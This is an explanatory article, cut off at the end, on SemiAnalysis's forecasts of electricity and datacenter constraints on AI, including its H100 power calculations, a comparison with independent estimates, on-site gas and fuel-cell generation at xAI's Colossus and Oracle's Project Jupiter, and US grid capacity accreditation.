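# Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis on electricity and the AI datacenter buildout

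## The 2024 forecast that power and datacenter space would limit AI

Dylan Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts the supply of AI chips, the construction of datacenters and the electricity both will need. According to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel grew up in his parents' motel, joined online hardware forums at 12 and worked at a quantitative risk firm after university. SemiAnalysis began as a solo venture and has grown since 2020. 张 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* that it had about 90 people by November 2025.

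SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter, part of it free, and sells its main datasets separately. It sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to chip vendors, investors and hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta), and its *Energy Model* to investors, power producers, datacenter developers and utilities. Many of these customers invest in or plan around the shortages that SemiAnalysis forecasts, so the firm has a commercial reason to find shortages early and to be right about them.

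In March 2024 SemiAnalysis published *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), the forecast that made electricity a central part of its work. The report's subtitle ends "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips", a claim about the binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage sets the limit at a given time. A company with 100,000 chips and power for only 40,000 gains nothing by buying more chips. SemiAnalysis expected the limits on chip production to ease during 2024 and some large buyers to have nowhere to put the chips they had ordered.

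### From chips to megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both measure power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours. An average US home draws about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, and a 300 MW datacenter campus uses as much electricity as about 200,000 homes, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024) in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*.

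The industry measures datacenters by critical IT power, the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and other building systems. Analysts convert this to the electricity a site takes in using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power entering the datacenter divided by the power its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Rented corporate datacenters typically run at 1.5 to 1.6, and designers of AI datacenters aim for less than 1.3. A known flaw of PUE is that it counts fans inside servers as IT equipment.

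Patel and colleagues used the H100 as their example. It was then Nvidia's leading GPU, the type of chip on which companies train and run most AI models. The chip itself is rated at 700 W. Processors, memory and network parts in the same server add about 575 W per GPU, and a share of the cluster's storage, management servers and switches brings the total to 1,389 W.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
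|---|---|---|
| Critical IT power needed | 20,480 GPUs × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
| Average IT draw | 28.4 MW × 80% utilization | 22.8 MW |
| Average draw from the grid | 22.8 MW × PUE of 1.25 | 28.4 MW |
| Energy in a year | 28.4 MW × 8,760 hours | 249,185 MWh |
| Annual bill | at $0.083 per kWh | $20.7 million |

The 28.4 MW figure appears twice because the 80% load and the PUE of 1.25 happen to multiply to exactly 1. An operator still has to secure more power than that, because the site would draw about 35.6 MW with every server at full load and the same PUE.

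The inputs were also less certain than the decimals imply. Seven months later, Ontiveros and colleagues estimated an H100 cluster of about the same size at 25.9 MW, roughly a tenth lower. The March estimate was based on Nvidia's own server design, which includes more storage than most buyers install.

### The forecast and the estimates it rejected

SemiAnalysis built its forecast by repeating this calculation for each AI chip on the market, including those that companies such as Google design for themselves. It predicted how many of each chip would ship and multiplied that number by the power used by the chip and the equipment around it. Bank analysts expected Nvidia to ship three million GPUs in 2024, which would need about 4.2 GW, nearly a tenth of the world's datacenter capacity at the time.

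To estimate supply, SemiAnalysis used a database of over 3,500 North American datacenters, which included forecasts of when unfinished ones would open. It added regional totals for other continents from another firm, Structure Research, and tracked notable sites by satellite. A company runs short of power when the chips it will receive need more than its datacenters can deliver.

Using this method, SemiAnalysis forecast that world demand for critical IT power would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, with AI using about 40 GW of the 2026 total. Annual growth would rise from 12–15% to 25%. US capacity would need to triple between 2023 and 2027, and datacenters would use 4.5% of the world's electricity by 2030. These figures agree only roughly, because SemiAnalysis also attributed 90% of the growth from 2023 to 2026 to AI, which is about 42 GW and slightly more than the 40 GW it forecast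 for all AI use in 2026.

SemiAnalysis contrasted these figures with two others that it considered badly wrong, one too low and one too high. The low one came from the International Energy Agency (IEA). SemiAnalysis read the IEA's *Electricity 2024* as implying that AI datacenters would use 90 TWh in 2026, which it converted to about 10 GW of critical IT power, or 7.3 million H100s. It estimated that Nvidia alone would have shipped chips with the power needs of more than five million H100s by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis therefore expected AI demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025, well before 2026.

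The disagreement was about AI rather than datacenters as a whole. IEA (2024) estimated that datacenters, cryptocurrencies and AI together used about 460 TWh in 2022 and could double that towards 2026. The world's datacenters would use about 840 TWh in a year at a constant 96 GW, which is less than the IEA's doubled figure of about 920 TWh, though that figure includes cryptocurrency mining.

The high estimate was that datacenters would use 7,933 TWh by 2030, or 24% of world electricity generation. It was the worst case in a paper that predates the wide use of AI chips. Such calculations multiply growth in internet traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic, then subtract something for efficiency gains. SemiAnalysis objected that all three inputs are very hard to estimate. A training run can also occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for months while sending little over the internet, so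 traffic is almost no guide to the electricity it uses.

Elon Musk had offered a third view, that AI computing was growing tenfold every six months and would soon run out of transformers and then electricity. SemiAnalysis agreed about the physical shortages but rejected his growth rate. It had tracked growth of 50–60% a quarter, or about 2.4 times in six months.

### Buildings, connections and generation

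The "power crunch" in the March 2024 report covers three different shortages, which later discussion has often merged. There may be too few suitable buildings, too few grid connections, or too little generation. Each shortage needs a different remedy. Liquid cooling helps with an unsuitable building but not with a missing substation, and a new power plant doesn't help if a rack's wiring cannot carry the load.

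The subtitle's claim is about buildings, and the free half of the report supports it. Nvidia's eight-GPU server needs 10.2 kW, and most colocation datacenters, whose owners rent out space and power, could supply about 12 kW per rack. Operators could therefore put only one such server in a rack they had expected to fill, or leave whole rows empty to give the remaining racks 24 kW each.

Around 90% of colocation cost is for power and only 10% for physical space, so leaving floor space empty adds just 2–3% to the cost of owning an AI cluster. Distance is the greater problem, because racks in one cluster should sit within about 30 meters of the network core if the operator wants to use inexpensive optical links. "Datacenter space" therefore mostly means electrical and cooling capacity in the right place. Adding that capacity to a finished building can be impossible because there is no room for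 more generators, transformers and pipes. Meta halted planned projects to redesign them for AI, and by October 2024 it had demolished one building under construction.

The free half has much less on grid connections. Its best example is Amazon's $650 million purchase of a nuclear-powered campus with a promised 1,000 MW, which spared Amazon a wait for generation or transmission. SemiAnalysis expected only the first building, of 48 MW, to open soon. The firm later shifted its emphasis to connections, reporting in December 2025 that Texas was receiving tens of gigawatts of datacenter requests a month but had approved barely more than one gigawatt in a year. It also said that the large sites opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023. A shortage of new connections would therefore have had little effect on the datacenters opening when the forecast came out.

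SemiAnalysis came close to arguing that generation would not be a limit in the United States. It described American natural gas as abundant and cheap, and told investors who hoped datacenters would push up the gas price to calm down. But abundant gas does not mean there are spare power plants to burn it, and the free half of its article includes no count of those. The firm did think that adding enough generation would be very hard in Europe.

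### Where to build

SemiAnalysis argued that a training cluster can be built far from any city, wherever the economics and the rules on data allow, because training runs for weeks or months, needs little outside connectivity and is not sensitive to network delay. Training servers also draw around ten times as much power as ordinary ones and run closer to their maximum. SemiAnalysis expected inference, the work of answering users' requests, to become the larger load eventually, but operators could spread it over many sites. Electricity should therefore matter more in choosing a training site than it did for earlier datacenters.

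Patel and colleagues judged countries on three criteria: cheap electricity, a supply that can withstand shocks and expand quickly, and low carbon emissions, since hyperscalers had made climate commitments.

| | Average price per kWh | Power supply | Verdict in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.083 | Almost 40% gas, from domestic fields; coal down from 37% in 2012 to 20% in 2022 | Best placed, with most of the AI clusters under way |
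| China | $0.092 | 61% coal; the best builder of new generation | Would probably lead in gigawatt sites if it could get the chips |
| European Union | $0.18 | Heavy reliance on imported gas; nuclear output in decline | Under 4% of the world's AI computing; no gigawatt clusters planned |
| Gulf states | Among the lowest anywhere | Very good conditions for solar | Rapid growth from a small base: 115 MW in the UAE in 2022, 330 MW by 2026 |

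Electricity price matters less in this ranking than its place at the top of the list implies. The 20,480-GPU cluster would cost about $52.6 million a year to power at Ireland's $0.211 per kWh, against $20.7 million at the US average. But SemiAnalysis put all hosting costs, including electricity, at about 20% of the cost of owning a GPU cluster, so an operator in a hurry might well pay the Irish price. Carbon emissions didn't decide the ranking either, since France's electricity, at 0.057 kg of CO2 per kWh in one training study, is far cleaner than the US average of 0.387. The United States had the advantage because it could add a great deal of supply quickly and with little exposure to foreign fuel.

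Singapore's 900 MW of datacenters used more than 10% of national generation, and the government stopped approving new ones for about four years. Developers, many of them Chinese, then planned up to 1,000 MW of datacenters a few miles away in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

China fits the subtitle poorly. It could build the power and the datacenters, but US export controls denied it the chips, so chips were what limited it. This part of the assessment has held up. In a November 2026 entry, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI datacenter.

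### How the forecast has held up

Writing for SemiAnalysis in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) say the firm's March 2024 report forecast that US AI power demand would rise from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026. They call the forecast "very accurate", but they wrote on December 30, 2025, before its final year had begun. As evidence, they cited the backlog of connection requests in Texas, which measures how much power developers want rather than how much chips use.

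Independent estimates count different things, so they need converting before they can be compared. The one closest to SemiAnalysis's in method comes from Epoch AI, a research group that also works from chip sales. Epoch multiplied the rated power of all AI chips sold through 2025 by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling, and got about 30 GW worldwide. SemiAnalysis's H100 figures give almost the same multiplier (1,389 ÷ 700 × 1.25, or 2.48). Dividing Epoch's total by a PUE of 1.25 to remove cooling and other overhead leaves about 24 GW of critical IT power at the end of 2025, compared with SemiAnalysis's 40 GW for 2026.

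Capacity would have to grow by two-thirds in a year to close that gap. Electricity use at AI-focused datacenters rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). Another year of growth at that rate would bring the 24 GW to 36 GW. The world forecast looks somewhat high but not far off.

The US forecast looks more doubtful. In SemiAnalysis's figures, 28 of the 40 GW, or 70%, are in the United States, while Epoch AI assumed 50% in its projections. Those shares of the 24 GW give 12 to 17 GW of US AI capacity at the end of 2025, so reaching 28 GW a year later would take growth of between 65% and 130%. In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, estimated current AI demand at only 5 GW, S&P Global reported. Smooth growth along SemiAnalysis's path would have passed 9 GW by then. The later estimate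 of 24 GW deserves more weight because it is based on sales records, but it counts all chips sold, including any that have nowhere to run yet.

Electricity consumption is a harsher test. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all US datacenters used 192 TWh in 2024, including cooling. It projects growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 302 TWh. On the assumptions of the 20,480-GPU example, 28 GW of AI capacity would use 245 TWh. That would leave less than 60 TWh for all other US datacenter workloads, which is not credible.

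Most of the conflict comes from the 80% utilization rate. Smith and colleagues also use 80% for training, as a measure of computing activity, but they assume inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030, because operators size them for the busiest hours. They also assume an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, so an inference server would average at most 36% of its rating. If AI equipment as a whole averaged half its rating, at the laboratory's PUE of about 1.14, 28 GW would use about 140 TWh, which fits within the total. AI would still account for 46% of US datacenter consumption, while EPRI's 2026 study, as summarized by Energy Central, put the current share at 15–25%.

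These benchmarks are all uncertain. Smith and colleagues had little measured data on inference, and the national total is disputed. McCarthy (2026) reported an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh for US datacenters in 2025, a third above the Berkeley path.

Utilization also affects how far off the IEA's figure of 90 TWh was. SemiAnalysis converted it to 10 GW by assuming that each gigawatt of critical IT power draws a steady gigawatt at the meter. At half load, 90 TWh would support about 18 GW. About 24 GW of chips had been sold by the end of 2025, so the IEA's figure still seems too low, but by less than SemiAnalysis argued.

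Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reported that the consultancy Gartner forecast 132 GW of demand from all datacenters in 2026. If that figure includes cooling, dividing it by a PUE of 1.4 gives 94 GW for IT equipment, close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 96 GW, but if it covers only IT equipment, SemiAnalysis's forecast was more than a quarter below Gartner's. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2030 can't be checked yet. Its 4.5% share would be about 1,400 TWh, while the IEA now expects 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand, and Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh.

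SemiAnalysis was right about the direction and approximate size of the increase, when much of the published work relied on data from before the AI boom. The evidence doesn't support calling the forecast "very accurate", at least for the US figure, where plausible readings of the independent estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

Outsiders can reproduce the 20,480-GPU calculation but not the forecast. Half of the March 2024 report is for subscribers only, including its coverage of transformers, generating capacity, construction costs and Meta's building plans. The chip-by-chip shipment forecasts and the site database are sold separately. Without them, outsiders cannot check which companies SemiAnalysis expected to run out of datacenter capacity, or whether those companies did.

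Calling the forecast accurate is also in some tension with its prediction of a shortage. The 28 GW and 96 GW figures are calculated from chip shipments, on the assumption that every chip is installed in a powered rack. If 28 GW of AI equipment is running in the United States at the end of 2026, datacenters cannot have limited the use of chips by much. Pandey and colleagues offered a way to resolve this tension, which was that developers had begun to generate their own power from gas on site. But by their own account, every major AI cluster outside Musk's company xAI still ran on the grid.

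## Generating power on site instead of waiting for the grid

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis was reporting that every leading AI company and hyperscaler had followed xAI in ordering its own power generation, most of it fueled by natural gas. A developer that builds a power plant beside its datacenter doesn't have to wait for a utility, which can take years to connect a large site. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who leads SemiAnalysis's infrastructure and power research, also told Latitude Media in July 2026 that utilities pay no penalty for postponing a promised connection, and that an AI company about to spend some $50 billion on a gigawatt of capacity wants more control over the date.

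The industry calls this generation "behind the meter". The meter counts electricity where the site's wires join the grid's, and everything on the customer's side is behind it, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, sort sites by what the connection allows. At a grid-parallel site, both the grid and the local plant can supply the datacenter. They give three versions for a 1,000 MW load:

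| Grid-parallel site | Local generation | Import limit | If all local generation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | The grid carries the full load |
| Plant-led, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | The grid carries the full load |
| Plant-led, limited connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | The site must shed or replace 750 MW |

An export-only site may sell surplus power to the grid but may not import any to run its servers. Its generators still stay synchronized with the grid, which helps keep the site's frequency steady. An off-grid site has no working grid connection, so its own plant must supply all its power and keep that power stable.

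Many developers plan to use on-site generation as "bridge power" until the utility connects them, then keep the generators as backup. Developers of the largest projects are more likely to plan to stay off the grid. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the biggest campuses proposed in 2025 intended to build and run their own off-grid supply, while others planned to combine grid power with smaller on-site plants.

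### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI set the pattern in Memphis, Tennessee, where it built Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024. It rented 16 MW gas turbines small enough to travel by ordinary truck, and added 34 truck-mounted engine systems from a supplier called VoltaGrid. Within a year of asking for grid power it was also drawing 150 MW from the local utility, partly because it had agreed to cut its demand at peak times.

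*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought a Memphis warehouse for the project in March 2025 and had about 200 MW of cooling in place by late August. It estimates that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months for a similar build. xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

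The title of the September 2025 report calls Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World", which was a forecast. Solaris, the turbine rental company, did not expect to have 1.1 GW running for xAI until the second quarter of 2027, and some of that was for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW of IT power. The largest site is now New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW.

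Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 could therefore have from about 680 to 1,320 MW of IT power, and it is uncertain which of the two sites is larger. With cooling included, at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 would need about 1.3 GW in total, which makes it a gigawatt site by total power but probably not by IT power. Pandey and colleagues listed Amazon's clusters for Anthropic among those on the grid. On-site generation gave xAI a fast start, but a grid-connected rival still caught up.

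### Choosing the generators

The December 2025 report compares the main types of gas-fueled generator. Utilities buy heavy-duty turbines, usually for combined-cycle plants, where heat from the exhaust also makes steam to drive a second turbine. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like car engines. Fuel cells, nearly all from Bloom Energy, turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

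| | Unit size | Delivery and installation | Cost per kW | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | Above 250 MW | Orders for 2028–29 and later; 24–30 months to build and test | No price in the free half | Over 60% in combined cycle |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months; 2–4 weeks to install | $1,700–2,000 | Good at full load, poor at part load |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months; up to 10 months to install the larger ones | $1,700–2,000 | Better than turbines at 50–80% load |
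| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | Weeks to install | $3,000–4,000 | About 49–57%, from the stated fuel use |

Pandey and colleagues observed that the supplier that is still taking orders and can offer a credible delivery date usually wins, regardless of other specifications. Orders since then fit that observation. By September 2026, utilities and datacenter developers had bought up turbine production past 2030, and AI buyers were turning to engines, which few utilities want. SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid datacenter orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

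An off-grid plant is expensive mainly because it needs spare machines. The US grid is available 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. To come close to that, an off-grid plant must keep meeting demand when one unit breaks down while another is out for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a site that needs 200 MW. The operator would install 26 engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW. At $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, the extra 86 MW costs about $150–170 million. Nine 30 MW turbines, totaling 270 MW, would provide the same backup. Larger machines are more efficient but harder to back up, since a single 400 MW turbine needs a second one as a spare.

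At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid is supplying 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of critical IT power, a ratio of 1.64. Most of the extra capacity covers cooling and other building loads on the hottest days, and spare engines add only 10–17%.

### Orders and the 20-day payback

In September 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI datacenters, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter. It expected about 3 GW of US datacenter IT capacity to be running on behind-the-meter power by the end of the year, though elsewhere in the same report it describes the 3 GW as already running. The orders are for generating equipment, and at the Shackelford ratio, 3 GW of IT capacity needs about 5 GW of generators, equivalent to roughly 7% of the orders.

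To explain why buyers accept the cost, Holbrook and colleagues compare a power plant with the revenue it makes possible. They put a plant for 1 GW of critical IT power at about $5 billion. They estimate that a gigawatt can earn up to $100 billion a year from inference, at gross margins above 90%:

$5 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.9) × 365 days ≈ 20 days

All three inputs are SemiAnalysis's own estimates, and the company sells the model behind the revenue figure. The plant cost is plausible. Engines at the Shackelford ratio and December 2025 prices would cost about $3 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Fuel cells at the ratio planned for Oracle's New Mexico campus would cost $6–8 billion per gigawatt.

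The revenue figure matters far more. At $10 billion a year and the same margin, the payback takes 203 days. That revenue is close to the $10–12 billion per gigawatt that Pandey and colleagues gave for AI cloud revenue nine months earlier. But the margin would fall, because chips and buildings do not get cheaper when customers pay less. A 90% margin on $100 billion leaves $10 billion of costs. If those costs held steady, revenue of $10 billion would leave nothing to pay for the plant.

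The calculation also credits all the profit to the power plant, which is a small part of the investment. A better comparison is between building a plant and waiting for the grid. For a company whose chips would otherwise sit idle, starting six months early brings in $5 billion in revenue even at the lower rate, as much as the whole plant costs. On-site power can therefore be a sound choice even if it doesn't pay for itself in 20 days, provided the grid connection would come that late.

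### From an order to a working plant

Finance is the first obstacle. A developer could once seek a gigawatt grid connection with a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant takes billions up front. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer before they commit. The customer wants a credible opening date, which the developer can't offer until it has borrowed the money for equipment deposits. xAI avoided this problem by paying for its own plant. Other companies buy electricity under long contracts from firms such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators.

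Next comes the air permit. Regulators work out a plant's "potential to emit", the pollution it would release running at full output all year. For most gas plants without a steam turbine, 250 US tons of any one pollutant triggers a full federal "major-source" review, with pollution modeling, required control technology and public comment. The pollutant that usually matters is nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Holbrook and colleagues take a well-controlled plant that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour:

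250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

The same plant reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW, a quarter of what a gigawatt campus needs. In Dallas and Houston, which fail the federal ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons, which the plant reaches at about 26 MW. A developer can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable cap on operating hours or fuel use. Fuel cells emit much less NOx, and Texas authorized one 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee, though a permit does not require a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

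The United States has plenty of gas but often lacks the pipelines to deliver it to a particular site. One campus is seeking an air permit for 5,230 MW but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines. Even with gas and generators, an on-site plant needs transformers and switchgear, as does the datacenter next to it.

Skilled workers are also scarce. SemiAnalysis projects a shortage of 288,000 datacenter construction workers in 2027. Combined-cycle plants require boilermakers, and the country has only 10,200 of them. Engines don't require boilermakers, but they do require electricians, who are also needed for the datacenter itself. Fuel cells require neither boilermakers nor pipe welders.

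### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in southern New Mexico, has run into several of these obstacles. In November 2025 its developer applied for permits for two gas-turbine plants, East and West, each with proposed emissions just below the 250-ton line. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the developer offered to cap it at 248.9. The New Mexico Environment Department considered a limit so close to the line unenforceable, and the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons.

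The applications drew more than 7,000 public comments. In March 2026 the state's environment secretary approved a public hearing and put off the decision by several months (Prokop 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). The developer withdrew both applications in April and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which cut projected NOx emissions to about 37 tons a year.

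The project still faced pipeline and permit problems after the change in technology. The gas pipeline had no approved route when it missed its contractual date of August 15, and SemiAnalysis expected the first gas in April or May 2027. The state Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding in August, but in mid-September it unanimously lifted the stay and denied an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

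By then the regulator had about two months left before its November 23 decision deadline. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported in October that construction of the power plant had not begun. Late that month, county commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize notice of a potential breach of the project's bond agreement because the developer had proposed a connection to the utility El Paso Electric (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*).

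At Project Jupiter, generating power on site has so far led to the kind of wait it was meant to avoid. On November 5 the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the public hearing. It was the first time the developers had sought more time, and their finished buildings still had no power, according to Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*. It is unclear whether the department ruled by November 23. A lawyer for the developer had said delay would cost $325 million a month from November, News From The States reported.

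### Running without a grid

During training, tens of thousands of GPUs draw full power while they calculate, then pause together to exchange results or save a copy of the model, and the load can drop almost to idle in a fraction of a second. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, cite Google measurements of swings of about 15 MW at an AI datacenter, compared with 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud datacenter. Some engineers made GPUs do pointless calculations during the pauses to keep the load level, which would waste energy worth tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site.

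Fossil-fuel generators can change their output by only 5–50 MW a minute. On a large grid, the momentum of many heavy spinning generators absorbs faster changes in demand, but an isolated plant has only its own generators. At Colossus 1, swings in demand of 10–20 MW several times a second put damaging stress on the turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when they resume, so the turbines carry a steadier load. At the 2024 prices in the June 2025 report, two hours of storage for a gigawatt would add $380–800 million to the cost of a $5 billion plant.

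Batteries and fuel cells may not supply enough current during a short circuit to trip the protective breakers. Engines and turbines deliver a surge of five to ten times their normal current, which is enough to trip them, but the electronics on batteries and fuel cells limit the surge to between 1.2 and 2 times. Fuel cells also need help with sudden jumps in load. SemiAnalysis estimates that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored energy very quickly, though the largest precedent is 58 MW.

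A grid connection removes most of these difficulties but creates a risk for everyone else on the grid. Datacenters switch to backup power when grid voltage dips, and in July 2024 a faulty line in Virginia caused 1.5 GW of datacenters to disconnect at once. A study for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that one fault in West Texas could disconnect 1.5–2.5 GW of datacenters. Losing more than 2.6 GW could start a cascade of failures.

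### Pollution, carbon and reliability

Residents and environmental groups have fought xAI's turbines in both Tennessee and Mississippi. In December 2025 the Memphis-area Air Pollution Control Board upheld the company's emissions permit but was skeptical of gas turbines (Hardiman, 2025, *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical*). Opponents are also in federal court, challenging the exemption Mississippi gave the Southaven turbines under a state rule for trailer-mounted equipment. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that federal emission standards cover all but the smallest turbines, which makes xAI's shortcut harder to repeat.

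SemiAnalysis called building the power plant across the border a "genius move", and it did speed up the project. A different agency issued the permit, but the plant is still close to Memphis. Load swings can also increase pollution, since many modern turbines keep NOx emissions low only above about half of full output.

The industry's main response to concerns about pollution is to use fuel cells, but annual emissions tonnage doesn't measure the concentrations people will breathe. New Mexico regulators noted that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of Project Jupiter's fuel-cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

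Fuel cells do little to reduce carbon emissions. In July, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put Jupiter's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's. By mid-October the figure was 8.8 million, according to *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026), which also reported that Oracle's planned renewable energy might not supply the site directly. With 2.45 GW running all year, 8.8 million US tons is about 0.37 kg per kilowatt-hour, only slightly below the US grid average of 0.387 that SemiAnalysis cited in 2024.

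On October 16, Oracle and the developer announced a redesign that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%, or more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*). At full output, the plant would have to emit 0.3 kg or less per kilowatt-hour, but fuel cells with the fuel use that SemiAnalysis reports emit about 0.32–0.37 kg. Most of the cut therefore probably comes from a lower limit on how much the plant may generate. In its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), Oracle defends the campus more broadly, arguing that it will bring jobs and public revenue and help keep the United States at the forefront of AI.

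Solar panels and batteries need neither an air permit nor a gas pipeline. Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small datacenter in Nevada on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries, with the grid as backup, and Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. At that rate, the site would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with the roughly 9 to 88 hours that off-grid gas projects plan for. SemiAnalysis argues that buyers now accept more interruptions and that training can restart from a saved copy. Its best example is Microsoft's Atlanta site, which has no on-site generation for its GPUs, but Microsoft chose that site for its reliable utility power.

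Critics have dismissed behind-the-meter plants as "science experiments". Holbrook and colleagues respond that they count 3 GW of datacenters running this way. The criticism is weak for engines and turbines, which have long track records. It is stronger for fuel cells at Jupiter's scale, because the largest fuel-cell plants operating in December 2025 produced only tens of megawatts. The Shackelford campus, where OpenAI was about to start up more than 500 engines in September 2026, will be a better test of whether a gigawatt datacenter can run reliably without any grid power.

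## The US grid shortfall and the policy debate over it

The case for on-site power depends on how little the grid can offer. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in June 2026, combines a building-by-building forecast of datacenter demand with a model of 40,000 US generating units. It concludes that the country will have no spare dependable capacity by 2027. Regulators had been working on the same problem since 2025, and they disagree about who may connect to the grid, on what terms and at whose expense.

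### What a power plant counts for

A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce. Grid operators plan with a smaller figure, accredited capacity, which is the part of that output they count on when supply is scarce. Many calculate it as effective load-carrying capability (ELCC), an estimate of how much a plant adds to the reliability of its grid. A gas plant is accredited for less than its nameplate capacity because it can break down or run out of fuel.

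Solar loses much more of its reliability value as more of it is built. Panels across a region produce power at about the same hours, so each new gigawatt mostly adds power when existing panels are already producing it. Once solar covers afternoon demand, the hour with the highest risk of a shortage moves toward sunset, when extra panels produce little. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give additional solar essentially no credit when they calculate how much firm capacity an area needs.

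Batteries are limited by how long they can discharge. Suppose a grid is short by 1 GW for eight hours, and by 2 GW during the middle four. The first gigawatt of four-hour batteries covers the extra shortage in the middle and earns full credit. The second gigawatt must cover the remaining eight-hour shortage, but it stores only 4 GWh, so it can supply just 0.5 GW throughout and earns half credit. Eight-hour batteries would earn more credit at first, but their credit would also fall once they had covered the shortages they can last through.

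SemiAnalysis expects solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW of nameplate capacity a year but to add little to the accredited total. It expects less than 10 GW of new gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027, because satellite images and construction records show too few plants far enough along. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. The firm forecasts about 15 GW of new accredited capacity a year after retirements, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade.

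Accreditation also depends on the operator's rules. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, changed how it credits gas plants, which cut its accredited supply by 14 GW. In *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?*, Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey (2026) describe this as one of PJM's mistakes. But they also report that PJM lost about 21 GW of generation to frozen equipment and fuel problems during a storm in January 2026, which suggests that the old rules gave some plants too much credit.

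### Headroom and the PJM auction

Grid headroom is what remains for new customers:

accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves = headroom

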